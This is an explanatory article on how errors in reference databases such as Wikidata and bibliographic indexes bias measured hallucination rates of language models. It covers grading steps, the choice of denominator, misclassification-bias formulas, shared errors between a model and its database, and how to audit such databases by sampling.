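# Errors in reference databases and their effect on measured hallucination rates

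## Grading a model against a database and the errors that enter

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose. Developers and buyers compare models by their hallucination rates, the share of statements that are false. Because checking statements by hand is slow, many tests compare them with a structured database: a knowledge graph such as Wikidata (a free database of facts that volunteers edit), a bibliographic index such as PubMed, or a register of court decisions. When the model and the database disagree, the test counts a hallucination. Databases also contain errors, so the test counts some true statements as hallucinations and misses some false ones that match an error in the database.

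The reference database is the source whose records a test treats as true. A record is the entry for one entity, such as a person or a journal article, and a field is one attribute in it, such as a birth date. A claim is one checkable statement from a model's output, and each claim is graded as supported, contradicted or not found. The measured hallucination rate is the share of claims graded as false, while the true hallucination rate is the share that are actually false. A reference error is any difference between a recorded value and the true value.

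### One birth date, from question to verdict

In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) link 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia, using copies of both dated 1 November 2025. A Wikidata statement has a subject, a property and a value. For Einstein's birth, these are Q937 (the identifier of Einstein's record), P569 (date of birth) and 1879-03-14. To test models for hallucinations, Shen and colleagues sampled 2,000 such facts, turned each into a question ("When was Albert Einstein born?") and asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, without giving them any documents to consult.

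The first step in grading is to extract the claim being tested. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm on March 14, 1879, the sentence contains two claims, a place and a date, and only the date is being tested. This step is trivial for short answers, but in other cases the choice of what to count as a claim can greatly affect the result. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. If we treat a reference as a single claim that a certain paper exists, 55.4 percent of responses failed because no index contained the title. Only 14.9 percent were entirely correct if we also count the identifier, journal, year and authors as claims.

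The next step is linkage, which means finding the record that the claim is about. FactNet needs no search because each question comes from a record, but a citation check does. Topaz and colleagues searched for every cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, treated records with a text similarity of 0.90 or more as candidates, and reviewed the candidates by hand. Linkage can fail through a false match, which ties the claim to the wrong record, or a missed match, which leaves the claim without a record although one exists.

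The grader then has to interpret the field. According to Wikidata's *Help:Dates*, a stored date includes a timestamp, a precision code (11 for a day, 9 for a year) and a calendar, among other parts. In one example, from the record of the poet Adam Mickiewicz, the timestamp is 1 January 1838 but the precision is 9, so the date means only "1838". A program that reads the timestamp and ignores the precision code would mark "April 1838" as false. Statements also have a rank (preferred, normal or deprecated), so when a record holds several birth dates, whoever builds the grader has to decide how it picks one.

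The next step is to compare the model's answer with the database entry. "March 14, 1879" and "1879-03-14" are different strings, so Shen and colleagues normalise date formats, units and alternative names before matching them. An answer of just "1879" is harder to grade because it is true but incomplete. Some tests have a class for partly correct answers. FactNet's probe sorts responses only into correct, hallucinated and refused, so how "1879" is graded depends on the matching rule.

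Our example matches, so the verdict is "supported". If the model had answered March 15, the verdict would have been "contradicted", and the procedure would not have required anyone to check a birth register in Ulm. Shen and colleagues define a hallucinated response as a factually incorrect one, but the procedure can detect only a mismatch with the stored value.

A "not found" result depends even more plainly on the reference. In a separate fact-checking task, Shen and colleagues labeled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They then removed Wikipedia's tables and infoboxes (the summary boxes beside articles) from the evidence and kept only sentences. The claims stayed the same, but those whose evidence was entirely in the removed parts went from "supported" to "not enough information".

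### Working from the record back to the answer

In the Einstein example, the grader starts from the model's sentence and looks for a record, whereas *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the database. Its program draws a random entity from Wikidata, picks three facts about it and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that covers them, for instance the occupation, birthplace and children of Robin Williams. One filter sets aside refusals. A second compares the remaining responses with the entity's Wikipedia description and rejects those that seem to be about something else. For each response that passes both filters, the program turns the three Wikidata facts into sentences and uses language models to decide whether the response contains each one.

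With this method, the grader doesn't have to split free prose into claims, but a fact that the response omits counts as incorrect, just like a fact that it gets wrong. The resulting rate therefore combines omissions with false statements. If the Wikidata value is itself wrong, a well-informed model is marked incorrect whether it states the true value or omits the fact.

The program also hides missing records by discarding any entity with fewer than three usable facts, so the questions concern entities that Wikidata documents at least moderately well. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata covers topics, cultures and languages unevenly.

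An earlier design tried to use the structure of the database to make grading more reliable. In *ERBench*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) built questions from relational databases, which store data in tables under explicit rules. One kind of rule, a functional dependency, states that some fields determine others. For example, a film's title and year determine its director and length. Such a rule can be used to write a question (does *Star Wars*, from 1977, run for more than 60 minutes?) and to check both the answer and the reasoning behind it. Another kind, a foreign key, links a field in one table to a record in another, so a question can go from a film to its director's birth year. *ERBench* leaves it to the database's owner to decide whether the rules hold. Even when they do, they guarantee only that the data is consistent, so a table with exactly one length for each film can still have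 every length wrong.

### What the rate divides by

Once the claims have verdicts, teams calculate the hallucination rate by dividing one count by another, and two teams with identical verdicts can publish very different rates depending on which counts they use. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, declines 100 and makes one claim in each of its 900 answers. The database supports 600 of those claims, contradicts 100 and has no entry for 200.

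| Counted as false | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | All questions (1,000) | 10.0% |
| Contradicted | Answered questions (900) | 11.1% |
| Contradicted | Claims with an entry to compare (700) | 14.3% |
| Contradicted or not found | All questions (1,000) | 30.0% |
| Contradicted or not found | Answered questions (900) | 33.3% |
| Contradicted or not found | Everything except supported answers (400) | 75.0% |

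All six have some rationale. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for abstentions. With W wrong answers, C correct ones and N questions, the rate over all questions is W/N and the rate over answered questions is W/(C+W). W/N equals W/(C+W) multiplied by the share of questions answered, (C+W)/N. A model can therefore lower W/N by declining to answer more often, without becoming more reliable when it does answer. Oh and colleagues use the rate over all responses.

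The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models as a share of all responses, 10.2 percent, but it declined 52.1 percent of the prompts. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 percent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3 percent of the prompts and fabricated 13.0 percent.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a denominator like the one in the table's last row. They took their reference answers from authoritative documents rather than a database, and they divide wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. The resulting rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. That rate is a share of the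 remaining 61 percent, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 percent of all questions.

Robertson and colleagues report two rates. The first is the share of non-abstaining responses that were about the wrong entity, which was 8.2 percent for GPT-5. The second is the number of incorrect facts divided by the points available to the responses that passed the entity filter, which was 23.9 percent for GPT-5. The two rates cannot simply be added because their denominators differ.

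Shen and colleagues describe their rates as shares of the questions that a model did not refuse. But in their breakdown for GPT-4o in English, the wrong, correct and refused shares for dates are 34.2, 63.4 and 2.4 percent, which add up to 100. The 34.2 percent is therefore a share of all responses, and the wrong share of answered questions is 35.0 percent. The difference is small because GPT-4o refused so few questions, but for a model that refuses half of them, counting only answered questions would double the rate.

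Graders must also decide how to count claims that have no database entry. Topaz and colleagues count a title as fabricated if none of their four indexes contains it, and they acknowledge that this could misclassify real works that aren't indexed. Using four indexes reduces that risk somewhat, since OpenAlex alone found 548 real works from outside biomedicine. Another citation audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), covers 69,557 citations from ten models and checked 40,529 of them against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A rate based on the checked citations therefore describes 58 percent of the citations the models produced.

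### Records that someone else keeps

Statistical agencies have worked with this problem for decades. They now base much of what they publish on administrative data, the records that an organisation keeps to run a service or apply a law, such as tax returns, hospital registrations and building consents. Denmark took the first census from registers alone in 1981. Reusing administrative records costs less than a survey and spares people another questionnaire, but the agency did not design the records, does not control them, and wants information their keepers may never have needed.

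Anyone who grades a model against a database is also using data collected for another purpose. Wikidata is not strictly administrative data, but its editors did not write it as an answer key, and a bibliographic index exists to help people find papers. *Topics of statistical theory for register-based statistics*, a 2011 Statistics Norway paper by Li-Chun Zhang, defines any use of data as secondary if the data were first collected for a different purpose.

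The first phase of Zhang's two-phase framework covers how well a single source serves its keeper's own purposes. It traces the variables from the keeper's ideal concept to the final value in the file, and the objects (people, events, transactions) from the set the keeper wanted to the set in the file. Errors can arise at every stage of both. Statistics NZ's *Guide to reporting on administrative data quality* (2016) illustrates two such errors with a shop chain whose system records only card payments. Cash sales can never enter the data, which is a frame error. If a manager forgets to run the reporting tool for a week, that week's card sales are missing even though they could have been included, which is a selection error.

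Phase two begins when someone uses the source for a new purpose, usually together with other sources. The new purpose brings a new target concept and a new target population. Variables have to fit the new concept, values may need recoding, and records from different sources must be linked to the right units. Statistics NZ recommends applying this phase even to a single dataset, because it separates errors in the source from errors caused by using the data to measure something else. In a hallucination test, the model's claims are the second source, and linking them to records is a phase-two operation.

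Separating the two phases is useful because one type of error can become another between them. Zhang gives the example of a job register that has not yet received the report of a dismissal. In phase one this is a missing event, a selection error. In phase two a statistician counts everyone with a hiring and no dismissal as employed, so the gap becomes a wrong value for that person. The same happens in a knowledge graph. If a minister resigns and no editor enters the end date, a model's true claim that the minister has left office is graded "contradicted". The error appears as a false value, but correcting it means adding the missing entry. Such delays can be long. Zhang reports that updates and corrections to the Norwegian job register may take many years to become negligible.

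Two sources can also disagree when both are correct. In an example from Statistics NZ, someone loses a job and applies for a benefit in the same period in which the employer reports taxable pay. Similarly, when an article appears online in December and in print in January, two indexes can give different but defensible publication years.

*Extending TSE to Administrative Data* (Reid, Zabala and Holmberg, 2017) added a third phase for estimation and output. In a hallucination test, this phase is the division in the table above.

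### A catalogue of errors, step by step

In April 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a catalogue of errors in administrative sources, grouped into three families. Measurement errors concern the values in the records, representation errors concern which entities have records, and processing errors arise as people prepare, combine or model the data. The table lists each type of error by the grading step it first affects.

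| Error type in the ONS catalogue | Step of grading | What it can do to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: validity | Read the field | The field holds a baptism date, and the question concerns the birth |
| Measurement: reliability | Read the field | Repeated recordings of one birth give different dates, so the verdict depends on which one the database took |
| Measurement: missing record or value | Link; read the field | An attempt to record the person or the date failed, and the claim comes back "not found" |
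| Representation: undercoverage | Link | The database never set out to record this person, with the same result |
| Representation: overcoverage | Link | One person has two records with different birth dates |
| Representation: selection | Link; read the field | A resignation never reached the database, or a hoax did |
| Processing: data entry, coding, editing | Read the field | An import turns "1879" into 1 January 1879 |
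| Processing: imputation and other models | Read the field | The birth year is an estimate from an age in an old document |
| Processing: linkage | Link | The claim lands on a namesake's record, or a spelling variant hides the right one |
| Processing: identification and unit | Extract; link | A preprint and its journal version count as two works, or one sentence becomes the wrong set of claims |

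The ONS separates missing data from undercoverage by whether anyone tried to record the entity. This distinction helps in finding the cause, but a grader sees "not found" in both cases. Both also reduce coverage, the share of relevant real-world entities that have a record. The ONS treats linkage under processing, while Zhang's scheme treats it under coverage, since an entity that fails to link is effectively absent.

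In a validity error, the recorded value is accurate for one concept, but the question is about another. This type of error is the most likely to survive a careful check, because the record may match its source perfectly. (Zhang uses "validity" only for phase one and calls the phase-two version a lack of relevance; the ONS uses "validity" for the mismatch with the new purpose, which is the sense that matters in grading.) Wikidata has a separate property for baptism dates, which its help page describes as a good substitute for birth dates where only baptism records survive. If an editor puts the baptism date in the birth field, a model that gives the true birth date, a few days earlier, is marked "contradicted". Checking the entry against the parish register would not reveal the error, because the register gives the same date.

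Different types of error can produce the same value, as Wikidata's birth dates of 1 January show. According to a February 2022 count on the Wikidata help page, there were 23,879 birth dates on 1 January, compared with 10,999 on 2 January and 10,972 on 3 January. If real births fall about equally on the three days, nearly 13,000 of the 1 January entries have some other origin. The help page lists several explanations. Officials may have registered 1 January because nobody knew the day, which is a validity error because the field then holds a legal birth date instead of the actual one. Or a conversion between databases may have added the day when the source had only a year, which is a processing error. Editors had already marked 1,649 of the 1 January entries as deprecated, compared with 6 for 2 January.

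### Errors of the grader

The program that compares the answer with the record can also make mistakes. It may fail to recognize a paraphrase, or misread "the 14th of March" as a different date. Wrong judgements about whether the answer agrees with the record are grader errors, as distinct from reference errors, which are faults in the record itself. Either kind can make a verdict wrong on its own, and occasionally the two cancel out.

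Published validation figures mostly concern the grader. Robertson and colleagues compared their fact check with human judgement and found 87.74 percent agreement. The participants saw three Wikidata facts and decided whether the model's response explicitly stated each one, so they had no reason to consider whether the facts were true. Jackson and colleagues likewise chose their grading model for its agreement with manual grading. A grader could score 100 percent on such a test however many errors the reference contained.

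FactNet's human audit checked whether Wikipedia passages express the Wikidata statements they are linked to. From 4,200 items, Shen and colleagues estimate that 92.1 percent of these links are correct. This figure measures agreement between two sources that are not independent, since some Wikipedia infoboxes take their contents from Wikidata.

Distinguishing the grader's errors from errors in the database takes two comparisons. First, a person judges the answer against the same record the program used, which exposes the grader's mistakes. Then a person checks the record against better evidence, such as a birth certificate. An audit sample is a random selection of records or verdicts checked in this way.

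Two further measures describe the database and grader together. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the grading marks as false, and specificity is the share of true claims that it marks as true. Even with a flawless grader, both can be low if the database is poor. Database errors lower specificity when they contradict true answers, and they lower sensitivity when the model's answer contains the same false value. For example, if a model learned a wrong birth date from Wikipedia and Wikidata has the same date, the grader will mark the model's answer "supported", and a human who repeats the comparison will agree.

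## How reference errors change a measured hallucination rate

Anyone who knows a test's sensitivity and specificity can work out what rate it will report. Suppose that a share h of a model's claims is false, and leave aside claims for which the database has no entry. With a sensitivity of Se and a specificity of Sp, the test marks a share Se of the false claims and a share 1 − Sp of the true ones as false. Adding the two groups gives

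measured rate = h × Se + (1 − h) × (1 − Sp)

If 200 of 10,000 claims are false, the true hallucination rate is 2 percent. A test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 would flag 190 of the false claims and 294 of the 9,800 true ones. That makes 484 flagged claims, or a measured rate of 4.84 percent, which is more than double the true rate. About three in five of the flagged claims are true.

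| True rate | False claims caught | True claims marked false | Measured rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | +3.0 |
| 2% | 1.9% | 2.94% | 4.84% | +2.84 |
| 20% | 19.0% | 2.4% | 21.4% | +1.4 |
| 37.5% | 35.6% | 1.9% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 57.0% | 1.2% | 58.2% | −1.8 |

The bias equals the false alarms minus the missed hallucinations, (1 − h)(1 − Sp) − h(1 − Se), so it is zero when the two are equal. Here that happens when the true hallucination rate, h, is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.05), or 37.5 percent. The measured rate is too high when h is below that value and too low when h is above it.

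The lower the true rate, the more the measured rate depends on specificity. At a true rate of 2 percent, losing a point of specificity adds 0.98 points to the measured rate, while losing a point of sensitivity subtracts only 0.02. The test also understates progress. If a model's true rate fell tenfold, from 20 to 2 percent, its measured rate would fall only from 21.4 to 4.84 percent.

Official statistics has the same problem whenever an agency counts things that a program has sorted into categories. Statisticians call it misclassification bias, and *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) gives the equation above for any two-way classification. In an example from *A new generic method to improve machine learning applications in official statistics*, a local government uses satellite images to count houses with solar panels. Its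 program correctly classifies 98 percent of the houses with panels and 92 percent of those without. Of the 10,000 houses, 1,000 have panels, but the program counts 1,700.

The same paper explains how a more accurate program can produce a worse total. A program with ten false alarms and ten misses makes 20 mistakes, but its total is exactly right. Another with nine false alarms and five misses makes only 14, but its total is four too high. Similarly, if the sensitivity in our example rose from 0.95 to 0.99 while the specificity stayed the same, the measured rate for the 2 percent model would go from 4.84 to 4.92 percent, slightly further from the truth.

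Those values of sensitivity and specificity are invented, but published tests of graders suggest realistic ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested a judge, a program that decides whether retrieved passages support a claim, on 7,479 facts from Wikipedia. The judge confirmed 91.5 percent of them, but only 2.2 percent of 3,065 altered facts, in which the value came from another entity. If the Wikipedia facts are all true and a test counts every unconfirmed claim as false, the specificity is 0.915 and the sensitivity 0.978. A true hallucination rate of 2 percent would then be measured as 10.3 percent. Counting only contradicted claims as false would raise the specificity. The sensitivity would probably be lower for a model's own mistakes, which are often closer to the truth than a value taken from another entity and therefore harder to catch.

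### Why more claims do not help

Grading more claims reduces random error but not the bias from reference errors. Suppose the true hallucination rate is 2 percent and the measured rate is 4.84 percent. With 100 claims, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.0 percent, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 claims, it narrows to about 4.4 to 5.3 percent and excludes the true rate.

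Kloos and colleagues criticize some of the literature for mistaking this precision for accuracy, on the assumption that noise cancels out in a large dataset. In their example, half of 300,000 objects belong to the category of interest, and the program is poor, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6. Counting the program's labels for all 300,000 objects gives an error of 5 percentage points. Checking a random 1,000 by hand and ignoring the program gives a typical error of 1.6 points. Meertens (2021) points out in *Misclassification bias in statistical learning* that estimators that reverse the bias also need such a hand-checked sample.

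These calculations treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed. *A new generic method* lets the true rate change from one period to the next, as it does when more households install solar panels, but assumes that the program is as good at recognizing panels as before. An evaluator who measures sensitivity and specificity on one language model and applies them to the next makes the same assumption, which is much less safe in this case because the new model may have been trained on the database used to grade it.

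### What a wrong record does

Suppose the grader and the linkage are perfect, and the only faults in the measurement are wrong values in the database. A share e of the records is wrong. The model errs at rate h, whether the record is right or wrong. When the model and the record are both wrong, they give the same wrong value with probability c. Every claim then falls into one of five groups.

| Record | Model's claim | Share of claims | Verdict |
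|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | (1 − e)(1 − h) | Supported |
| Right | False | (1 − e)h | Contradicted |
| Wrong | True | e(1 − h) | Contradicted |
| Wrong | False, same value | ehc | Supported |
| Wrong | False, different value | eh(1 − c) | Contradicted |

Adding the three contradicted groups gives

measured rate = h + e − he(1 + c)

If 3 percent of records are wrong, the true hallucination rate is 2 percent and there are no coincidences (c = 0), the measured rate is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.0006, or 4.94 percent. True claims that the database contradicts account for 2.94 percentage points of this. For an accurate model, the measured rate is therefore nearly the sum of the model's error rate and the database's.

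The formula is a special case of the bias equation, with a specificity of 1 − e and a sensitivity of 1 − ec. Wrong records therefore distort the measured rate mainly by lowering specificity, at least as long as the model's errors are independent of the database's. Even if every pair of wrong values matched, the sensitivity would still be 0.97, and the measured rate would be 4.88 percent instead of 4.94. The bias is negative only when h exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is at least 50 percent.

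How often two wrong values match depends on the field. If a field has only two possible values, such as whether a person is alive, two wrong values must match, so c is 1. Two wrong birth dates could differ in thousands of ways, so c is close to zero unless both errors have a common cause, such as a habit of entering 1 January when the day is unknown.

Nobody can tell from the verdict alone whether a contradiction comes from a model error or a reference error. *Beyond Questions* cites a claim that the cinematographer Robbie Ryan was born in 1977 as an example of a genuine model error, because Wikipedia lists 1970. Wikipedia may well be right, but the comparison would have given the same result if Ryan had been born in 1977 and Wikipedia were wrong.

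### A model that repeats the database's errors

Suppose 3 percent of the records in a reference database are wrong, and a model repeats all of those errors and gets 2 percent of the remaining records wrong. Its true hallucination rate is 3 percent plus 2 percent of the other 97 percent, or 4.94 percent. The copied errors match the database, so the test doesn't count them, and the measured rate is only 1.94 percent.

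The independent model has a true hallucination rate of 2 percent and a measured rate of 4.94 percent. The copying model has a true rate of 4.94 percent and a measured rate of 1.94 percent, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. The test has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.97 for the independent model with c = 0, and a sensitivity of 0.39 and a specificity of 1 for the copying model. Both models were tested with the same database and the same flawless grader, so sensitivity and specificity must depend on the model as well as the test.

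Real models presumably fall in between. Suppose a model errs on 2 percent of the correct records and, when a record is wrong, repeats the false value with probability s and otherwise gives the true value.

| Wrong values repeated (s) | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.94% | 4.94% |
| 25% | 2.69% | 4.19% |
| 50% | 3.44% | 3.44% |
| 75% | 4.19% | 2.69% |
| 100% | 4.94% | 1.94% |

As a model copies more of the reference database's errors, its true hallucination rate rises and its measured rate falls by the same amount. A developer who trained a model to agree more closely with Wikidata could therefore lower its measured rate while making it less accurate.

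The table leaves out cases where the record is wrong and the model gives a different wrong answer. These are probably common with obscure people, for whom records are poor and models have read little. If w is the model's total error rate on the wrong records, including the copied errors, the bias is e(1 − s − w), which is always between −e and e. So if 3 percent of the records are wrong and the measurement is otherwise perfect, a measured rate of 4.94 percent means the true rate is between 1.94 and 7.94 percent. Knowing s and w would narrow that range, but grading more claims wouldn't.

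### Why models and databases share errors

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. This training rewards the model for reproducing what the text contains, whether or not it is true. Such collections typically include Wikipedia, along with many websites that copy it. Wikidata and Wikipedia also take data from each other, and some Wikipedia infoboxes get their values from Wikidata. If a wrong birth date spreads in these ways, it will appear many times in the model's training text.

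Models also make many errors that they didn't copy from their training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining would produce errors even if the text contained none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, it recovers a 2024 bound by Kalai and Vempala, which says that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

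When a model guesses a birthday it barely saw in training, the guess will rarely match an error in the database, so these mistakes behave much like those of the independent model. They should become less common as models memorize more. Memorizing more won't remove copied errors, because the model has already learned them. Shared errors therefore probably make up a growing part of the best models' remaining mistakes, but this is an inference from how models learn, and nobody appears to have measured it.

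A model should be more likely to copy an error the more widely it has spread. When a bad import affects only Wikidata, the true values still appear in books, news reports and obituaries, and the model will often have learned them. Few sources contradict an error that began in Wikipedia years ago and has since been repeated in newspapers.

A model and a reference database can also share an outdated value. If a minister resigns after the model's training text ends and nobody updates the database, the model's claim that the minister is still in office is false but matches the database, so the test marks it as supported.

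The problem is worse if the model can search the web while it answers. If it looks up the value in the reference database, it will repeat nearly every error there, and the test will measure little more than how accurately it copies.

According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a Google benchmark treats Wikipedia as the truth when it tests the knowledge stored in a model rather than what the model can look up. Where Wikipedia is wrong, such a benchmark gives a model credit for having memorized the error.

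Direct counts of how often models repeat particular errors from Wikipedia or Wikidata are hard to find, so the case for shared errors rests mainly on how models learn. Such a count would be fairly simple to make. Wikidata keeps many discredited values and marks them as deprecated, so a researcher could select cases where the true value is well documented, ask a model without web access about them, and record how often it gives the deprecated value. This would estimate s for errors that someone had noticed. Unnoticed errors might have a different s, perhaps a higher one if they survived because every source repeats them.

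### The same problem in medical testing

Kloos and colleagues list epidemiology among the fields that have to deal with misclassification bias. Medical researchers also face shared errors when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection. The old test finds 80 of them and gives no false positives, and the new test is equally accurate.

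If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test finds 16 of the 20 infections that the old one missed. Researchers who trust the old test will count these 16 correct results as false alarms and put the new test's specificity at 98.3 percent instead of the true 100 percent.

If both tests instead miss the same 20 patients, they agree about everyone, and the new test will seem perfect even though it misses a fifth of all infections. This can easily happen when both tests depend on the same thing, such as a throat swab picking up enough bacteria. Patients with too few bacteria on the swab will test negative on both.

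The new test corresponds to the language model and the old one to the database. Independent errors in the reference make a good test or model look worse than it is, and shared errors make it look better. In medicine the result is usually just positive or negative, so two tests that are both wrong about a patient give the same result. A language model can give many different wrong dates, so if it gives the same wrong date as the database, the two errors are much more likely to have a common origin than to match by chance.

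Medical researchers can often reduce the dependence by choosing a reference test that works on a different principle, such as growing bacteria from the sample instead of detecting their proteins. Evaluators of language models have fewer options, because developers have probably trained their models on any large public database. The nearest equivalent is a source that is probably not in the training data, such as a paper birth register.

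### How accurate the best models are now

Reference errors matter most for models that rarely hallucinate. In the independent case with c = 0, correct claims make up more than half of the counted hallucinations when the true hallucination rate is below e/(1 + e). If 3 percent of the records are wrong, this threshold is about 2.9 percent.

Some recent models are close to that level, even on hard questions. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, and released a revised version in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has scores for two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, and its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds Claude Fable 5.2. The company's hallucination rates leave correct answers out of the denominator, so the table converts them into shares of all questions and of answered questions. The conversion ignores partly correct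 answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, while Argon makes the fewest errors because it declines about half of the questions. Suppose their measured error rates were the true rates, and someone graded the same answers against a database in which 3 percent of records are wrong. If the models' errors were independent of the database's, Argon's error rate on answered questions would rise from 4.2 to 7.1 percent, and about two-fifths of its counted hallucinations would be true claims. Fable 5.2's rate would rise from about 13 to 16 percent, and about a sixth of its counted hallucinations would be true claims.

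Reference errors can affect these scores too, because answer keys contain errors just as databases do. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or erroneous questions, removed those that had become too easy or were already public, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had reported a hallucination rate of 15 percent for that model on the old version, and its rate on the new version is 4 percent. The corrected questions may not explain this drop, because the rest of the question set changed at the same time and GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51 to 50 percent.

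AA-Omniscience is designed to be hard, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. Figures for everyday prompts are harder to find for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, which are probably worse than average. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

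AIgazine reported that OpenAI found 0.8 percent of claims by an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, to be incorrect on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. An AI model with web access graded the claims, so that figure has its own unknown bias. But if it were right, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors were independent of those in a database with 3 percent wrong records, a test against that database would give a hallucination rate of 3.8 percent. Nearly four in five of the claims it counted as hallucinations would be true.

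## Auditing a reference for wrong and outdated values

If 3 percent of the records in a reference database are wrong, an accurate model can seem to hallucinate more than twice as often as it really does. Evaluators rarely know a database's error rate in advance, but they can estimate it by checking a random sample of records against better evidence.

Knowledge graph researchers have worked out most of the method. They define a graph's accuracy as the share of its facts that are correct. Ojha and Talukdar's *KGEval* (2016) was an early attempt to estimate that share with less manual checking. It checked some facts by hand and used the results to infer whether related facts were correct. However, one wrong inference could lead to others, and the size of the error in the final estimate was unknown. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) used random sampling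 instead, which gives an estimate with a known margin of error.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Gao and colleagues call a fact correct if it is consistent with real life, which leaves a lot to the annotator's judgment. If a record gives a city's population as 4.8 million and a census gives 5 million, whether the two are consistent depends on how much rounding one allows. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, and they gave their annotators written rules for such cases.

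An auditor who wants to know how a database affects a hallucination test should allow the same margin of error as the test's grader. If the grader accepts any population within 5 percent, a record that is 2 percent off does no harm. The auditor should also specify the date for which each value must be correct, because a record that names last year's minister is still correct for a question about last year but not for one about today.

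The audit should cover the facts that the test uses, which may be more or less accurate than the rest of the database. In two knowledge graphs that Gao and colleagues examined, entities with many facts tended to have a higher share of correct facts. KGHaluBench skips entities with fewer than three usable facts, so an audit of all of Wikidata would probably overstate the error rate among the facts in that test.

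### Choosing an independent standard

Gao and colleagues told their annotators to identify the entity first, such as whether "Michael Jordan" meant the basketball player or the computer scientist, and then to look for the fact in several sources. Several sources are better than one only if they didn't copy from each other, and Wikipedia and Wikidata sometimes do. The documents closest to the event, such as a civil register for a birth or the court's own copy of a judgment, are better standards.

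Occasionally the person checking knows the facts first-hand. *MonperrusBench* (2026) tests models on the life of its author, who can grade claims about where he has worked, for example, without consulting a database. This avoids outdated records and confusion with namesakes, but his memory can still lapse, and the benchmark covers only one person, about whom models may be unusually accurate or inaccurate. An auditor could do this on a larger scale by asking a random sample of living people to check their own Wikidata records, although the people who reply might differ from those who don't.

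### How many facts to check

In a simple random sample, every fact has the same chance of selection. The usual formula for its size is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected error rate, E is the margin of error and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). Semnani and colleagues wanted a margin of 5 points at 99 percent confidence, where z is 2.576. They assumed the worst case, p = 0.5, and got 664 facts.

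A margin of 5 percentage points is too wide for a database in which about 3 percent of facts are wrong. For a margin of 1 point at 95 percent confidence, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01², or 1,118 facts. A margin of half a point requires four times as many, about 4,470.

The formula doesn't include the size of the database, which hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the whole. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, simulated audits of three graphs that were each about 90 percent accurate. To reach a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the audits needed an average of 116 checks for a graph of 1,860 facts and 131 for one of 101 million.

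The cost of an audit depends mostly on how long people spend on it. Marchesin and Silvello use an estimate by Gao and colleagues that an annotator takes 45 seconds to identify the entity a fact is about and 25 seconds to verify the fact. At that speed, checking 1,118 facts about different entities would take nearly 22 hours. Harder checks take much longer. The annotators whom Semnani and colleagues hired to look for contradictions in Wikipedia averaged 6.5 minutes per fact, or about 121 hours for 1,118 facts.

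### Sampling by entity

Annotators can save time by checking several facts about the same entity, because they have to identify it only once. Gao and colleagues had one annotator check 50 facts about 50 entities and then 50 facts about 11 entities. At the average times above, the first task would take 58 minutes and the second 29.

Gao and colleagues recommend two-stage cluster sampling. An auditor draws entities at random, giving each a chance proportional to its number of facts, and then checks at most about five randomly chosen facts for each entity drawn. The estimate is the average of the sampled entities' accuracies. An entity with 100 facts is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with 10, which makes up for checking only a few of its facts. On a graph of 2.65 million facts about films, this method took 1.4 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for a simple random sample. The two accuracy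 estimates were 88 and 90 percent, each with a margin of 5 points.

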